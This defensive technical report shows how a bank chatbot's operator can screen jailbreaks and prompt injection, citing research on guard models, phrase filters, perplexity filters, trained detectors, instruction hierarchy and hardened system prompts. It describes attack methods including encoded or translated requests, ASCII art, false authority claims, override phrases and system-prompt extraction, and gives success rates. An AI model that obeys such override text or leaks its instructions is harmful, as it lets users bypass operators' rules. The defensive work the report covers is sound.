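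It still achieved more than half of the goals, even though OpenAI's filter checked the answers as well as the requests. The filter also significantly increased refusals of harmless questions containing dangerous-sounding words, such as how to "smash" an exam. Yeo and colleagues were comparing the filters with their own proposed method, and neither filter was an especially strong choice. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 74% of direct requests in the 2026 CeSIA test. A better screen might have resisted the attack for longer, but the experiment shows that a detection rate on fixed prompts is a poor guide to how well a screen stops an attacker who can revise them.

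Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026) compares guard models on 7,232 fixed prompts from three public collections. The company, which tests AI models, did this in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guards are among those compared, and states that it conducted the analysis independently. Its headline measure is the F1 score, which combines recall, the share of harmful prompts caught, with precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful:

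F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on how many of the test prompts are harmful, so scores from different collections aren't comparable. A guard that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.92 if half the prompts are harmful. The same guard scores 0.70 if only 7% are harmful, as in the collection that Artificial Analysis took from a public chatbot. The company averages the scores from the three collections and also reports the two kinds of error separately. It concludes that no guard is best for everyone, since some catch more harm and others raise fewer false alarms.

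Its comparison covers only single prompts, not conversations or answers. It includes just two general models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, as an exploratory baseline, which is too little evidence to determine whether an operator should prompt a general model or install a guard.

### Should the screen reason first?

A schema with one boolean field doesn't allow visible reasoning, and the 2026 CeSIA test kept reasoning to a minimum. The test therefore can't show whether a screen would catch more if it reasoned before answering. Other researchers have compared screens with and without reasoning, mostly using guard models.

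*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but it could reduce the share of harmful content caught at strict settings, where a guard is allowed to flag very little harmless text. An operator with mostly honest users needs such a setting. The result agrees with the earlier finding that a reasoning guard's scores cluster at zero and one.

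*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compared guards trained from the same base model that differed only in whether they reasoned before giving a label. Reasoning didn't improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. When the researchers had a guard write its reasoning again, the verdict almost never changed, which suggests that the verdict was already fixed before the reasoning began. A much lighter type of model, which reads the text and outputs only a label, matched a reasoning guard.

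Reasoning may still be useful during training. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter guard trained on worked examples that go from the user's intent to a category of harm and then to a verdict. In use, the guard outputs only the labels. It outperformed several guards twice its size.

Other guards keep their intermediate reasoning steps as vectors inside the model instead of writing them out. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trained one on the output of a guard that reasons in words, and it beat that guard in six of nine comparisons. On 3,095 adversarial examples, the 3-billion-parameter guard in *RealGuard* (2026) did about as well as a guard of the same size that writes its reasoning out, with an F1 of 94.05 out of 100 against 93.97, and it avoided the delay of generating the text.

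Several of these papers have a conflict of interest because they promote their own guards, which skip written reasoning. Still, their results are similar enough to suggest that a trained guard performs nearly as well when it answers without reasoning first. There is less evidence for general models prompted to act as guards, such as Haiku 5.5, so an operator using one should test it on their own labelled messages with thinking on and off.

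### Harm that depends on who is asking

A customer asks the bank's chatbot how fraudsters persuade pensioners to transfer their savings, and explains that she trains branch staff. The answer may protect people if she is telling the truth or help her rob them if she is lying, but the screen receives the same text either way.

The CeSIA studies don't measure this kind of miss. Waibl and colleagues kept only prompts whose intent was clearly visible, so their tests include no borderline cases. Their nearest equivalent is a group of disguises that use invented roles, claims of authority and hypothetical situations. The median general model caught 86% of these and Haiku 4.5 caught 52.5%.

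One published remedy is to train the main model to begin every reply by stating what the user really wants. Yeo and colleagues did this by fine-tuning models on 100 disguised harmful requests mixed with ordinary ones. An automated attacker's success rate fell from 88% to 19% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 98% to 40% on GPT-4.1-mini.

Most operators can't fine-tune the main model, but they could ask a screen for the user's likely intent and pass it on. Another experiment tested a similar approach. The researchers took attacks that had already succeeded, added the intent that a fine-tuned model had inferred, and sent them to the original models. The attacks' success rate fell sharply for Llama and almost to zero for GPT-4.1-mini, but fell much less for Qwen-2.5-7B. However, the experiment reused old attacks, and nobody was trying to mislead the model that inferred the intent.

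All these methods infer the user's purpose from the user's own words. They can detect a dangerous request inside a story because the request is in the text, but they can't verify a customer's claim to train branch staff. Judging by Cisco Talos's logs, real attackers seem to use such claims most, so the bank would do better to make them irrelevant by having the chatbot explain how to recognise a scam but refuse to write a script for one, whoever is asking.

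### Requests that are harmless in each part

Another customer asks about transfer limits on Monday and how new payees are approved on Thursday. Honest customers ask both questions, so a screen that blocked either would be wrong nearly every time. Someone planning a fraud might ask them too, as steps towards a goal that no single message reveals.

Neither CeSIA study includes conversations, and Artificial Analysis lists them among the things future tests should cover. These sources therefore give no detection rate for a harmful request split across several messages. Showing the screen the whole conversation lets it check those messages together, but doesn't help with requests spread over several sessions or accounts. It also adds innocent text that can hide a harmful step.

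Screening the answer can help when the harm is easier to see there than in the question. Haiku 4.5 caught 64.6% of harmful requests but 92.1% of harmful answers. However, if an attacker splits a harmful project into small enough questions, each answer will be as innocuous as its question.

### Rules the screen was never told

A screen that checks only for harm will miss requests that the operator forbids for other reasons. In the 2025 study, the general models caught every prompt in the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but only between 3% and 30% of those in the "Expert advice" category. This is probably because asking for professional advice doesn't look harmful unless the model has been told that it is forbidden.

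In one of the 2026 study's two sets of prompt injections, many of the attempts to override instructions carried a fairly harmless request. Haiku 4.5 caught 5% of this set. PIGuard, which detects injections rather than harm, caught 85% and flagged none of the harmless prompts. A general harm screen would therefore probably miss a bank customer's attempt to cancel the rule against investment tips.

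The remedy is to give the screen the operator's rules. Some guards, including gpt-oss-safeguard and Granite Guardian, are designed to accept a written policy with each request, and any general model can take one in its prompt. Artificial Analysis wrote a broad safety policy for each family of such guards and used it unchanged on all three collections. It did not test whether the guards can follow one operator's particular rules, and lists this as future work.

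More instructions don't always help. When Waibl and colleagues added a list of harm categories to the prompt, three of the four models did worse than they had with the shortest version, even though the test followed those same categories. The bank therefore needs its own test set that includes both real questions about savings accounts and requests for investment tips. It also needs to repeat the test from time to time. The share of direct requests that GPT-5.2 caught fell by 4.3 percentage points over about six months, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

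### Text the main model can read and the screen can't

The main model is usually larger than the screen. If a harmful request is written in a form that only the larger model can interpret, the screen lets it through and the main model may comply. For example, Haiku 4.5 caught 41% of harmful requests translated into languages with little training data, while GPT-5.2 caught 89%.

A model's size alone doesn't reliably predict how well it screens, though. GPT-5 nano caught 94% of requests written in simple codes and flagged only 2% of harmless ones, so it was evidently decoding them rather than flagging all coded text. The larger GPT-5 mini caught 29% of the coded requests. In five of six pairs of related models, the newer or larger model flagged fewer harmless prompts, but in three of those five it also caught fewer attacks. Switching to a bigger screening model therefore may not help, and it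 gives up part of the saving that made a separate screen attractive.

An attack that gets past the screen can still fail. Waibl and colleagues tested whether screens recognised disguised requests, but not whether any main model could understand and answer them. Some of the pictures made of keyboard characters may have been unreadable to both the screens and a main model.

Two dedicated detectors, PIGuard and LLM Guard, caught 90% and 100% of those pictures. They also flagged 88% and 100% of the harmless ones, so they were detecting only the format. That would make the detectors useless for a site where people share such drawings. The bank's customers have no reason to send such drawings, so the bank could reject every message containing one with a simple rule, without a language model.

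## What can input validation filter out?

Input validation checks whether a message looks like an attack. A simple example is a rule that rejects pictures made of keyboard characters. A harm screen instead checks whether the customer wants something harmful, and the two checks often give different results. A customer who asks in plain English how to open an account in his dead uncle's name wants help with fraud, but his message looks ordinary. If another customer pastes in a jailbreak he found online and asks for a poem about overdrafts, his message looks like an attack, even though the poem would harm nobody.

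In their survey, Hong and colleagues also divide methods into those that analyse a prompt's text and those that infer its intent. Both kinds had blind spots in CeSIA's tests.

### Fields that have a format

Validation works best when the bank knows exactly what an acceptable answer looks like. If customers who want to freeze a card type their account number into a separate box, the bank's code can reject anything other than eight digits before a model reads it, and eight digits can't contain an instruction to the chatbot. Salesforce's guide for developers, *Validate User-Controlled Data Added to a Prompt*, gives the general rule that data should be left out of the prompt if it doesn't meet the criteria.

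A complaint to a bank has no fixed format. A customer disputing a payment may need to include names, sums, dates and a pasted email. Salesforce suggests two checks that can be applied to such text: a list of permitted characters or words, and a limit on length. A list of permitted characters can exclude invisible ones, and a length limit hinders attacks that rely on long role-playing scripts. Very long inputs can also make a model lose track of its safety instructions, according to *Input threats*, part of the AI guidance from the security non-profit OWASP. But the bank has to set the limit high enough for an honest account of a three-month dispute, so the limit won't block a one-sentence request for investment tips.

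### Why escaping doesn't work on sentences

Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries or by escaping punctuation, which means marking it as ordinary text. In a database command, an apostrophe ends a piece of text. When a customer named O'Brien fills in a form, the software escapes his apostrophe so that the database doesn't treat the rest of his name as a command. This works because the database language has a fixed grammar, so programmers can list every character that needs escaping, and the list is short.

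A chatbot's input contains markers that separate one speaker from another. OWASP advises developers to neutralise anything in untrusted text that resembles a role marker, a tag or a tool call, but warns that instructions written in ordinary language will still get through. For example, the chatbot should act on a request to freeze a card, but not on a request to disregard the rule against investment tips. Both requests work through the meaning of ordinary words and contain no special characters, so no escaping rule can disable the second while leaving the first intact.

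David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges persuades to act for them. For example, the bank's chatbot may be able to freeze any card, while each customer is allowed to freeze only their own. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is inherently confusable, so he relies more on conventional code that limits what the system can do.

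According to IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks*, developers can hardly parameterise what goes into a model, but they can parameterise what the model sends to other systems. When the chatbot sends a request to freeze a card, the bank's software can check the card number as strictly as it would check a form, and confirm that the card belongs to the logged-in customer. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's 2026 list of risks similarly tells developers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail and to restrict what the model may do.

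### Cleaning the text before checking it

Two messages that look identical on a screen can consist of different characters, and software that compares them character by character will find no match. Normalisation converts such variants to one standard form. OWASP recommends several steps, each of which handles something the others miss:

- Unicode normalisation replaces alternative encodings of a character with the standard one, and a separate step removes invisible characters.
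- Case-folding removes the difference between capitals and small letters. An ordinary lowercase function can fail here. On a server configured for Turkish, it turns a capital I into a dotless ı, so a search for an English word containing "i" finds nothing.
- A table of look-alikes maps, for instance, a Cyrillic "а" to the Latin letter it resembles. Unicode normalisation leaves such letters unchanged. OWASP also suggests treating a mixture of alphabets within a single word as a warning sign.

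These steps take little compute, and honest customers will rarely notice them. They stop disguised spelling from getting past later checks, but they don't change what the user is asking for.

*Broken-Token* (2025) looks for heavily disguised text another way, by counting the characters in each token. A model's vocabulary has single tokens for common words, but unusual strings break into short fragments, so encoded text has fewer characters per token than prose. The bank would probably need a different threshold for each language, since text in many other languages also breaks into fragments when the vocabulary was built mainly from English.

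### Lists of known attack phrases

Anthropic advises operators to filter messages for known injection patterns. The simplest such filter is a list of phrases, but one recent test suggests that it misses most attacks and can flag many harmless messages. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, wrote rules for four kinds of wording: commands to override earlier instructions, attempts to extract the system prompt, requests to adopt a persona, and signs of encoding. The rules caught 3.5% of the attacks in the main test and flagged no harmless messages there. When run on 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, system prompts or model behaviour, they flagged 337 (22.9%).

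These rules are meant as a minimum for comparison, and a security company's list would be longer. A filter at the bank could still flag a legitimate message by mistake. For example, a fraud victim might report a text message that told her to ignore previous warnings from her bank, and her description would match a rule against commands to ignore instructions.

David C advises operators to be wary of lists of known attack phrases, because attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways. OWASP describes the contest as an arms race and recommends using a constantly updated open-source or third-party list. Neither estimates how long a list stays useful, which would depend on how many attackers copy published wording rather than write their own.

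A filter can also match by meaning. It converts each message to a vector, an embedding of the whole text, and compares that with the vectors of known attacks. Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*, use cosine similarity, which for two vectors a and b is

similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

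The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A paraphrase usually points in nearly the same direction as the original, so this kind of list should stay useful longer than a list of exact phrases.

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) tested how well a list of English examples detects translated attacks. It measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless message. On one collection of standard jailbreak templates, AUC was 0.993 in English and between 0.847 and 0.884 after translation. The paper describes this as strong transfer, which is fair for a list with no examples in other languages. But even at 0.884, a harmless message outscores an attack about one time in nine, even though these attacks followed familiar patterns.

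### Perplexity filters

Attackers can also use software to search for a string of tokens that makes a model comply. The search selects tokens for their effect on the model, so the result usually looks like gibberish. A perplexity filter detects this by measuring how badly a language model predicts the text. For a message of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log P(each token, given the tokens before it))

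If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary prose scores low because each word narrows the choice of the next, while almost every token in machine-made gibberish is hard to predict. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Alon and Kamfonas that nearly 90% of strings from one method of generating such gibberish scored above 1,000.

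Because the formula averages over the whole message, a long ordinary complaint can hide a short burst of gibberish. With 100 tokens at a perplexity of 20 and ten at 5,000, the message scores only 33. *Broken-Token* describes a version that avoids this by scoring the text in separate chunks. That version is also more likely to flag payment references and tracking codes, which are harmless but also unpredictable. Alon and Kamfonas found that a perplexity threshold alone produced false alarms, and added a classifier that uses both the message's length and its perplexity.

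A perplexity filter can't distinguish fluent attacks from ordinary text. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tested several defences with six open models. The perplexity filter detected none of the attacks in 3,000 records. This is less surprising given that they had defined the attacks they were studying as fluent text with ordinary perplexity. The result doesn't show what share of all attacks the filter would miss, but it confirms that anyone can find jailbreaks online that the filter doesn't detect. The filter would also have missed the suspected attackers in Cisco Talos's logs, who mostly just claimed to have permission. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a perplexity filter alone reduced attacks much less than the small detector Prompt Guard did, and it reduced usefulness more.

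### Small trained detectors

A trained detector learns from labelled examples what attacks look like, so nobody has to write the rules. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for example, is an encoder, a kind of model that labels text without writing a reply. The larger of its two versions has 279 million parameters, according to *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026). It is far smaller than a model like gpt-oss-20b, so it takes much less compute to run.

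Shire and Kim tested Prompt Guard 2 and three other published models at their default settings. Two of them, ProtectAI's detector and DeBERTa-PI, were trained specifically to detect prompt injection. The harmless prompts came from the same security-related collection that had set off the phrase rules. For the last column, they wrapped some of those prompts in JSON, padded them with other text or gave them an official-looking opening.

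| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless security-related prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged after reformatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.9% | 15.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 18.0% | 22.2% |
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 80.4% | 100% |

The detectors that caught more attacks also flagged more harmless security talk. A different threshold would change each row, but Shire and Kim's work on their own three detectors suggests that it wouldn't remove the problem. The best of the three had an F1 score of 0.988 in the main test and flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts there, but it flagged 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. In one training run, it gave 32% of those prompts a probability of at least 0.9 of being attacks. None of the three detectors could keep an F1 of 0.95 while flagging 10%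 or less of the public prompts, at any threshold.

Shire and Kim then added harmless examples containing attack-like language to the training data. False alarms nearly disappeared on prompts written in the same style as the new examples, but remained common on the public prompts. They hypothesise that the detectors have learned the vocabulary and layout that accompany attacks instead of learning to recognise an attempt to override instructions.

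Subject matter also had a large effect. One of their detectors, based on the small model DistilBERT, caught nearly all attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial language but only 43.5% of those phrased in programming terms. It flagged only 1% of harmless financial texts but about a quarter of harmless legal ones, though the legal figure varied widely between training runs. The bank might therefore see few false alarms on questions about fees and many more on complaints drafted by a solicitor. All the prompts were in English, and OWASP advises operators to measure a detector's miss rate separately for each language they support.

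*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found a similar dependence on format when it tested detectors on the output of software tools. ProtectAI's detector flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in one collection and 66.9% in another. The flagged outputs contained no instructions, and a typical one confirmed a password. Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 0.6% of the same outputs. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs in the first collection, though it had flagged none of the harmless prompts in one of CeSIA's injection sets. A customer who pastes a transaction record or an error message into a complaint is sending similar text, so the bank can't rely on a false alarm rate measured on ordinary prose.

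Retraining a detector on the attacks it misses can create new errors. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 to recognise instructions planted in documents. As the detector learned to catch instructions planted in Wikipedia text, its false-alarm rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47%. The rate stayed at or below 3% on every other kind of document, so an average over all the documents would have made the increase look much smaller.

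### A language model shown known jailbreaks

Anthropic also suggests building a more general validation check by giving a language model examples of known jailbreak wording. The bank could do this in its existing harm-screen call by adding the examples to the prompt and a second true/false field for whether the message resembles an attack. The screen would then return true for resemblance and false for harm for the customer who wanted a poem, and the reverse for the one asking about his dead uncle's account.

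Such a model can recognise a paraphrase that shares no words with the examples. Unlike a phrase list, it may also distinguish a fraud victim quoting a scammer's instructions from a customer giving the chatbot instructions of his own. OWASP considers this the best approach for high-risk applications, but warns of delay, expense, uncertain accuracy and the risk of sending customers' messages to an outside service. Crafted text can also influence the detector, as it can any language model. Anthropic's guidance gives no catch rate for this design, so the bank would have to test it on its own messages, including some that only describe or quote an attack.

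A message can resemble an attack and still be harmless, so the bank need not block every match. OWASP recommends cleaning the text, stopping the request or only logging an alert, depending on the detector's confidence. It also advises telling users when their input has been blocked, unless it is clearly malicious. Wong and colleagues use their similarity score to choose among system prompts that range from mild guidance to strict refusal rules. The customer who pasted in a jailbreak could then still get his poem about overdrafts, but the chatbot would write it under stricter instructions.

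## How much can a hardened system prompt do?

Stricter instructions help only if the main model gives them more weight than the customer's words. The model's provider trained it to favour the bank's rules, but no software enforces this.

### Where the system prompt gets its authority

This kind of training goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI. They compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed ranking instructions instead, with the system prompt first, then the user's messages, then anything that tools return. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. If they conflict, it should ignore the lower-ranked one, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

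Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a procedure that starts with all possible replies and works down from the highest rank. At each rank,

replies still allowed = replies allowed so far ∩ replies that satisfy this rank's instructions

where ∩ means the replies that belong to both groups. If no reply belongs to both, the model should disregard the lower rank's conflicting instructions and leave the allowed replies as they were. Suppose the bank's system prompt forbids recommending particular investments. A customer who asks for an answer in Spanish narrows the allowed replies to Spanish ones that recommend no investment. A customer who demands the name of a fund is asking for something outside the allowed replies, so the model should disregard the demand.

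OpenAI now ranks instructions in four levels, from highest to lowest priority: its own system message, the operator's instructions (which it calls the developer message), the user's messages, and tool outputs.

No model computes these sets. Wallace's team instead fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of invented conversations. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) adds that ordinary chat logs reinforce the ranking, because the models in those logs nearly always obey the system prompt.

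The system prompt's precedence is therefore "not directly programmed but learned" (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*), and learned behavior can fail by accident or under manipulation. An operator also can't create this behavior by describing it in the prompt. When Wallace and colleagues wrote the ranking into the system prompt of a model that hadn't been trained to follow it, the model resisted attacks far less well than the trained one. Later methods, several of which *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) lists, also work mainly by changing the model or its training data. A hardened prompt relies mostly on the priority that the provider has already trained the model to give it.

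### How well models keep to the operator's rules

In early tests, models often failed to follow the system prompt when the user's message contradicted it. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) put one formatting rule in the system prompt and a contradictory one in the user's message, such as at least ten sentences against fewer than five. Six models from 2024 followed such rules 75% to 91% of the time when there was no conflict. When the rules conflicted, each model obeyed the system prompt between 10% and 46% of the time on average, and the models rarely mentioned the contradiction. All six also tended to use lowercase rather than capitals, for instance, so a rule's success depended partly on whether it matched what the model already tended to do.

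Results from 2026 are much better. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who all work for the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system rule and a single user message. On average, the models followed the rule 84.6% of the time. GPT 5.4 followed it 98.3% of the time and the open model Qwen 3 235B 60.4%. The two studies used different conflicts, so comparing them can't measure progress exactly, but the best models have clearly improved.

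Models also followed some types of rule more reliably than others, keeping to rules about permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time but obeying a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time. The bank's rule against investment tips is a topic rule, the kind models follow best. The bank should enforce limits on freezing cards in its ordinary code.

Models did slightly better at following the rule when the user openly asked them to break it (85.8%) than when an ordinary-looking request would have the same effect (83.1%). For Grok 4.20, the difference was ten percentage points. If the rule forbids recommending specific funds, a customer who asks which fund to buy makes the conflict obvious, but a chatbot asked for a complete savings plan may name a fund without either of them mentioning the rule.

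These messages were fixed, so nobody could revise one that failed. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 people to attack simple rules, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a banned word, and paid bonuses for success. Against GPT-5-Mini, only about 1.5% of attempts worked, but the attackers made 33 attempts per task on average and succeeded at 36.2% of tasks. OpenAI then trained the model further on conflicts that another model kept making harder. The attackers' success rate fell to 11.7% of tasks, even though they made 52 attempts per task.

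The bank can't do that training, but it can choose its main model. A larger model doesn't necessarily follow rules better. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested models that accept both images and text. When the user's instructions conflicted with the system message, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 19.1% for following the system message, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 8.4%.

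### The parts of a hardened prompt

Anthropic gives operators a short example system prompt for an invented company, AcmeCorp. It introduces the model as the company's ethical assistant and lists four values, each with a brief rule: integrity, compliance, privacy and respect for intellectual property. It ends with a fixed sentence for the model to use whenever a request conflicts with these values. Anthropic doesn't report how much the prompt reduces attacks.

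**Values and limits** give the model something to rank above the user's request. AcmeCorp's are very general. One is to refuse anything that violates the company's policies, which the prompt doesn't list. If the bank copied it, the model wouldn't know that investment tips are forbidden. A more useful rule would let the chatbot explain what an index fund is but forbid it to recommend a particular one. Stating what is allowed should also prevent some needless refusals.

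Firmer wording also helps. McCauley and colleagues wrote the same rules in three ways and tested them on users who openly asked the model to break them. The first version only stated the rule. The second added clauses, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. The third also prescribed a refusal, and the model passed only if it kept the rule and gave that refusal.

| Model | Plain rule | Strengthened rule | Strengthened rule and prescribed refusal |
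|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

Strengthening the rule with a few extra sentences cut the average failure rate from 21.7% to 6.8%. But Qwen 3 235B with the strengthened rule still did worse than GPT 5.4 with the plain one.

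**A fixed refusal sentence** gives the user no reasoning to dispute, and the bank's software can count it in the logs to find people who keep trying. A model that refused in its own words was marked as failing, so the lower average in the last column doesn't mean that models broke the original rule more often. The bank should still check that its model reliably uses the sentence before writing code that searches for it. AcmeCorp's version tells the user that the request goes against the company's values, which would be an odd reply to a customer who only asked where to put his savings. The bank could instead say that the chatbot doesn't recommend investments and offer an appointment with an adviser.

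**A narrow task** makes it easier to recognise instructions that don't belong. Wallace and colleagues distinguish open tasks, such as acting as an email assistant, from closed ones, such as translating or summarising a text. In a closed task, they argue, the model shouldn't follow any instruction inside the text. Suppose the bank has a separate tool that sorts complaints into five categories. The model can treat everything in a complaint as material to sort, including an order to do something else. The chatbot can't take this approach, because customers are supposed to give it instructions.

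**Delimiters**, like the tags around a message in the harm screen, can also mark text for the main model. In 2024, Hines and colleagues proposed a family of such markings, called "spotlighting", as a defence against indirect injection. Delimiters suit the complaint sorter, where all the marked text is data. For such tasks, Wallace and colleagues suggest that developers put the instructions in the system message and the text to be processed in a separate user message. In the chatbot, the role markers already show who wrote "recommend a fund". More tags would only confirm that and wouldn't settle whether the model should obey.

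**Example refusals** show the model how to decline. In one of Mu and colleagues' test cases, a user asks an assistant that writes sales emails to write to Apple's chief executive for help canceling a subscription. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email, while GPT-4o explained that it helps with sales emails and asked what the user wanted to sell. The bank could include a few exchanges like GPT-4o's and some borderline questions that the chatbot should answer, so that the model doesn't learn only to refuse.

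Users can supply examples too. Mu and colleagues filled conversations with 5 to 20 demonstrations of an unrelated task to see whether the model would drift from its system prompt. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5-Mini kept to the prompt in 88% of these tests. The examples came from the user, so the tests don't measure how much an operator's own example refusals would help.

### The self-reminder experiment

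An operator can also repeat its rules after the user's message, so that they are among the last things the model reads before replying. The best-known early test is *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (2023), by Xie, Yi and colleagues. They added a short reminder before and after each user message, telling ChatGPT to be responsible and avoid harmful or misleading content.

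The researchers took 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website and combined each with ten harmful requests, half for misinformation and half for things such as malicious software, to make 580 attacks. They ran every attack five times on each of four models.

| Model | Attack success rate without reminder | Attack success rate with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
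| Llama-2 | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% |

Vicuna, whose makers hadn't emphasised safety in training, gained proportionally the least. Xie and colleagues conclude that a reminder works only if the model has already learned the relevant values, which fits the later finding that a prompt can't replace training.

They also tested each half of the reminder alone. Neither half worked as well as both together, and the half before the message protected better than the half after it, so being next to the reply can't explain the whole effect. On 12 ordinary language tasks, ChatGPT did about as well with the reminder as without it, although it talked more about its responsibilities as an AI.

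The researchers had kept only jailbreaks that worked more than 20% of the time on undefended ChatGPT, so the 67.2% overstates how often an arbitrary jailbreak from the website would have succeeded. More importantly, the attacks were fixed, whereas a real user can keep revising. The team wrote two extra versions that told ChatGPT to ignore the surrounding instructions, and the reminder mostly still worked, but two prepared texts are a milder test than a persistent person. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) later tested the reminder on GPT-3.5 and found that it reduced the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks from 51.3% to 35.9%, but reduced the success rate of one kind of automatically refined jailbreak only from 72.8% to 67.2%.

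Newer models may need the reminder less. Guo and colleagues repeated the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked one, a method they call the sandwich defence. This made GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly reduced its general ability. They also tested other additions, such as explaining the ranking in the system prompt and having a second model rewrite the answers. On the version of GPT-5-Mini with extra training, these measures generally reduced ability more and added less protection, and some made the model less robust. An operator who moves to a stronger model should therefore test again whether its old reminders help.

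### Where the prompt gives way

A hardened prompt relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to persuade. If the bank uses the system prompt to require that a card belong to the logged-in customer, the model weighs that rule against whatever the customer writes, including reasons it shouldn't apply to him. Nothing he types can change the result if the bank's code does the check instead. The man in Cisco Talos's logs got a model to reverse its view of his bulk-mail campaign with one false claim.

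Long conversations probably make this worse, though the evidence is limited. Xie and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT reveal email addresses. With a single jailbreak, the reminder reduced success on common addresses from 62.6% to 21.0%. With a multi-step jailbreak that included an invented reply from ChatGPT appearing to accept its new role, success fell only from 93.2% to 80.0%. The exchange was short, so the invented reply may have mattered more than the length. McCauley and colleagues gave the user just one turn, because in longer conversations it is hard to separate the effect of a conflict from that of accumulated text. Wong and colleagues describe systems that repeat safety instructions as a conversation continues. The bank could do the same every few turns, but it would need to test whether this helps its own model.

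Operators tend to respond to each new incident by adding a rule. Mu and colleagues tested the effect of adding between one and 20 if-then rules to the system prompt of an adventure game. The success rate of every model tested, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, fell towards zero as the list grew, even though the users weren't hostile and no rules conflicted. The real system prompts they collected averaged 5.1 such rules. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may cope with longer lists. But *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* found in 2026 that adding a system message reduced accuracy on the underlying task by 30% to 70% in all 16 models it tested. Claude Opus 4.7's score, for example, fell from 83.1 to 52.4.

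Rules can also contradict one another. Suppose the bank tells its chatbot to help fraud victims and, after an incident, adds a rule never to discuss how fraud works. A customer then asks whether a text message she received is a scam. Both rules come from the bank, so ranking the operator above the user doesn't settle which one to follow. Under the policy that Guo and colleagues gave their checking model, the later of two equally ranked instructions takes precedence. If the chatbot followed that policy, it would refuse the customer only because the bank had added the second rule at the end.

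Finally, the main model can't verify a user's claims any better than a harm screen can. In a post about the cybersecurity safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic explains that legitimate and harmful hacking can differ only in who is doing it and what authorisation they have. It expects to block such work until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are trustworthy. If the bank's system prompt says that staff may see its internal fee rules, any user can claim to be staff. The bank's software should therefore include those rules in the prompt only when an employee has logged in.

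### Keeping secrets out of the system prompt

Operators sometimes put passwords, access keys or confidential business rules in the system prompt and tell the model not to reveal them. Wallace and colleagues describe extracting such text as straightforward, even from models told not to repeat it. Mu and colleagues studied 651 prompts that other people had already extracted from custom assistants in OpenAI's store and published.

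Newer models leak secrets less often. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5-Mini kept a password secret in 98% to 99% of cases in one test. But a persistent attacker needs only one success, so the bank should store its passwords and keys in software that the model can't read.

The rest of the prompt is less sensitive. Anthropic writes that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt isn't a cybersecurity risk. It says "we do not intend to prevent these types of interactions" and notes that it publishes its own prompts. But in an example for operators whose application reads outside documents, Anthropic tells the model never to let retrieved content make it reveal the system prompt.

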